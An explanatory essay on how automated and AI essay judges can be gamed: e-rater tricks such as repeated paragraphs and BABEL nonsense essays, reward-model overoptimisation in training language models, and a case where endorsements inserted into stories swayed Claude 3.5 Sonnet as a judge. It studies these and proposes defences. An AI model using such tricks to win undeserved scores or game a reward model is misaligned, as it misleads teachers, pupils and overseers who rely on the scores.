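Researchers usually measure agreement on work whose writers were not trying to please an AI judge. Once pupils, teachers or AI developers learn which features raise the score, they can add more of those features, whether or not the work gets better. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

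Suppose teachers score essays like the earlier judge A, with a weight of 0.8 on argument and 0.2 on fluency, and an AI judge scores them like judge B, with the weights reversed. If the two features have a correlation of 0.7, the teachers and the AI judge agree on 84% of random pairs. Now suppose pupils practise for the AI judge, and every pupil loses one standard deviation of argument and gains one of fluency. The AI judge's average score rises by 0.6 and the teachers' falls by 0.6, but the agreement rate is still 84% because the differences between pupils don't change.

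In practice, some pupils will change their writing more than others. If the size of the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to ability, the correlation between argument and fluency falls to 0.36, and agreement falls to 75% (it would be 66% if the features became unrelated). So agreement drops if only some pupils write for the AI judge, but can stay high if they all do, even though teachers think the writing has got worse.

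### Essay-marking programs that people fooled

ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, studied this problem early with its essay-marking program, e-rater. According to *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000), the program could at the time extract 50 to 60 features from an essay, and for each question it normally used the 8 to 12 that best predicted human scores. The full set included the number of verbs such as "would" and "might", phrases such as "in conclusion", and how closely the vocabulary resembled that of high-scoring essays.

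In a second study, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), the same researchers invited people to trick the program. Twenty-seven people, including linguists and ETS writing specialists, read a description of e-rater and wrote 63 essays, most of which they expected it to score too high or too low. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises the results, which the table compares with those for ordinary essays.

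| Agreement on a six-point scale | Ordinary essays | Essays for the trick study |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, same score | 68% | 52% |
| Two human readers, within one point | 99% | 92% |
| Program and a reader, same score | 48% | 34% |
| Program and a reader, within one point | 94% | 65% |

The human readers still ranked the trick essays similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, but E-rater's correlation with each reader was only about 0.4. E-rater overscored 26 of the 30 essays that their writers had expected it to overscore, 20 of them by at least a point. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs, sometimes slightly reworded.

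The essay that repeated one paragraph 37 times probably comes from this study. No More Marking tells the story without naming a source, and Wendler and Bridgeman mention the repetition but not the number. No More Marking says the program judged largely on length. That isn't quite right if the program was e-rater, which did not use word count, according to Powers and colleagues. But repeating a paragraph also repeats verbs such as "might", so a program that counts them can reward length without measuring it directly.

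Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later showed that an essay could score well without being true or even meaningful. In 2012 Time reported that e-rater had given top marks to an essay in which he blamed high tuition fees on greedy teaching assistants with private jets. Shortly before that report, a large study had found that marking programs and human readers gave similar marks to about 22,000 school essays.

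In 2014 Perelman and three students met once a week for four weeks to build the BABEL generator, which writes an essay of grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports on 38 of these essays that Perelman submitted to a GRE practice website. E-rater gave 16 of them the top score of 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

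By then e-rater gave credit for long and rare words and measured the development of ideas by the number and average length of an essay's sections. Perelman stresses that 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had 950 to 999 words. That is weak evidence about the effect of length unless we also know how long the other 22 essays were, but the top scores are clear evidence that an essay could score well on e-rater without making sense.

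E-rater had nevertheless done well on the usual test of agreement. On one of the two GRE essay tasks, Wendler and Bridgeman report a correlation of 0.74 between two human readers and 0.79 between a reader and the version of e-rater that the GRE adopted. On the other task, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. A program can therefore match or beat the human baseline on ordinary essays and still give top marks to nonsense. When people write essays in good faith, long words and well-developed paragraphs usually come with some meaning, but the BABEL generator produced long words without meaning.

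In response, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave many of them lower scores, but these were still far too high. Cahill and colleagues also trained a detector, which separated BABEL essays from real ones without error in a test on 41,260 essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged about 90, and human readers had given all but one of these the lowest score or no score.

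The detector solves the problem of BABEL essays, but it doesn't change what e-rater rewards in other essays. Perelman argues that pupils could still memorise rare words and pad their sentences, though how much they would gain is uncertain. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones, and 80–90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

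Some evidence also comes from real candidates. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools teach candidates to memorise long, well-written passages that are slightly off topic. The gap did not appear in Taiwan, so the candidates' first language is an unlikely explanation. Other ETS research found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and tended to overvalue long essays, so coaching may be only part of the cause.

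For the GRE, ETS used e-rater to check a human reader's score rather than averaging the two scores, and called in a second reader if they differed too much. The final score always came from people, so a candidate who fooled e-rater gained nothing unless a person was fooled too. No More Marking's system offers less of this protection, because AI judges make about nine tenths of the decisions that determine a pupil's score.

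### Training AI models on an AI judge's verdicts

AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to score well with an AI judge. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one large AI judge as a stand-in for people and training smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. When they optimised a language model's answers to score well with a smaller judge, that judge's scores kept rising, but the large judge's scores rose at first and then fell.

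One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one the smaller judge likes best. With this method, the improvement in the large judge's score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the first steps help, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. An agreement rate measured on ordinary answers reveals something about the start of this curve, but not where the peak is. Because the large judge was itself an AI model, the experiment shows how over-optimisation can happen, not how soon people would notice a decline.

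More recently, Fein and colleagues trained AI judges on votes for Reddit stories. Before they balanced the data, the story with more votes was the longer one in 65% of pairs. A small judge trained on the unbalanced data strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. A writing model trained to score well with that judge would probably learn to write longer stories.

Their best judges, trained on balanced data, matched the votes on 78% of pairs, but readers preferred one judge's top AI-written story out of 64 to its bottom one only 56% of the time. That is very low, because the best and worst of 64 are typically about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the judge's own scale. If the judge's scores correlated at just 0.3 with a reader's preferences, the reader would choose the judge's top story about 85% of the time. The observed 56% implies a correlation of about 0.05, or 52% agreement on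 random pairs of these stories.

Selecting from 64 stories is mild optimisation compared with training a model on the judge's verdicts. But it is doubtful that optimisation caused the whole drop, since the readers may have disagreed among themselves or found the stories too similar.

The change in the type of text probably matters too. Fein and colleagues tested their best judge, which had reached 78% agreement with human preferences, on five other collections of writing, largely AI-generated text and edited drafts. It agreed with the human preferences on 47–54% of pairs in four collections and 67% in the fifth, even though nobody had optimised these texts to please the judge.

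### Looking for tricks that work on current AI judges

Current AI judges are much harder to fool than e-rater was. A modern language model would almost certainly recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense and notice a paragraph repeated 37 times. In an article with Wheadon, Christodoulou describes trying to think like a hacker and finding no systematic way to get an undeserved top mark. Christodoulou also reads the best and worst pieces after every assessment.

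These reviews are reasonable evidence that pupils have not been gaming the system in crude ways. If they had, some of the top pieces would look obviously bad. But most pupils in the early trials had little chance to learn what the AI judges reward, so the reviews can't show what would happen after years of practice.

Thinking of possible tricks is a much weaker test than trying them. In the e-rater study, the writers knew how the program worked, but only 10 of the 24 essays they expected it to underscore received a lower score from it than from the human readers. A modern language model is even harder to predict. An effective trick might also be hard to notice. A pupil could ask a chatbot for 64 versions of an essay, use an AI judge to pick the best one, and submit it without knowing why it was picked.

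At least one early test suggests that writers could trick an AI judge. When No More Marking tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, endorsements inserted into the stories could sway the model's choices. The company has since changed its system, and the trick may no longer work. Christodoulou and Wheadon accept that they still need to test the system with deliberate attacks, like the ones researchers use on facial recognition, and they have some ideas for how to do it.

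Their main safeguard is that teachers see every piece twice, which they expect to reveal any serious problem immediately. This should work for a terrible essay that the AI places near the top, because both teachers would probably reject it. A trick that raises a score modestly would be much harder to spot. Suppose it adds 40 points, or one standard deviation, to an average pupil's score. If teachers and the AI scale normally agree on 83% of random pairs, a teacher's choice would contradict the scale in about 36% of comparisons involving this piece. The rate would be 22% for an average piece without the trick, and two human judgements are far too few to detect the difference.

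If all the pupils learned the same trick, the agreement rate might not change, as in the example at the start of this section. But No More Marking already compares new work with older, graded pieces to keep its standards constant, and it could ask both teachers and AI judges to make these comparisons. If the AI judges' ratings rose sharply over the years and the teachers' did not, pupils might be learning to write for the AI.

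A controlled trial would test this more directly. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to be told that an AI will judge their writing and to practise with its scores for a term, while the others practise with teachers' marks. AI judges and teachers who didn't know which class a pupil was in would then assess everyone's writing. If the AI's scores rose more than the teachers' in the first group, pupils would have learned to do something that the AI scores more highly than teachers do. No More Marking's trials can't test this because they compared judges, not pupils who had prepared in different ways.

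### Changes in teaching and in human judgement

Pupils' writing can drift towards what an AI judge rewards even if nobody cheats. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of an AI that rewards only long-windedness, which would eventually lead teachers to teach long-winded writing. Assessment specialists call such effects on teaching "washback". AI feedback could speed this up. No More Marking's first trial also gave pupils AI-written comments on their work, and if such comments reflect the same preferences as the AI's verdicts, pupils will learn those preferences even if no teacher deliberately teaches them.

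In 2013 the National Council of Teachers of English, an American association, argued in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* that automated marking forces teachers to neglect what matters most in writing. The danger is plausible, but the evidence at the time was thin. In its own bibliography, the association complained that a major book on automated marking contained no studies of its effects in real classrooms. The association's criticisms also concern programs that counted surface features, so they don't apply directly to language models.

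Human marking has washback too. Perelman cites a report from 1983 about a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers noticed that a batch of papers used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The candidates had learned a formula for seeming coherent. An AI judge that compares two essays at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others use the same formula, so someone would have to check for this separately. Washback can also be beneficial. If an AI judge really rewards good arguments, pupils who write for it will learn to argue better.

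AI judges may change how teachers mark as well as how pupils write. NCTE claims that computers match human markers only because the humans have learned to mark like computers, for instance by ignoring whether an essay's facts are correct. Research in Wendler and Bridgeman's volume gives this claim limited support. Adding two measures of topic vocabulary to e-rater barely improved its predictions of human scores on GRE essays, and the researchers concluded that readers gave content little weight. But matching vocabulary is a crude measure of content, so the readers may have cared about aspects of content that e-rater could not detect.

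Teachers could come to trust the verdicts of current AI judges. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgements of chatbot answers, people were willing to change their own choice in 34% of disagreements. If teachers did the same, an AI judge that agreed with 75% of their independent choices would agree with more than 83% of their final choices. The AI would not have improved, and the increase would not be evidence that it shared the teachers' original criteria.

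Teachers' criteria are unlikely to have moved towards the AI's during No More Marking's first trial, because teachers had not yet had a chance to learn what its AI judges preferred. The risk is greater now that the company advises schools to monitor teachers by how often they agree with the AI. The company could check for this using the nearly three million pieces of writing that people judged before the AI judges were introduced. Today's teachers could rejudge some of the same pairs without seeing any AI verdicts. Their criteria have probably moved towards the AI's if they agree with the AI more often than the earlier teachers did, and agree with the earlier teachers less often than those teachers agreed with each other.
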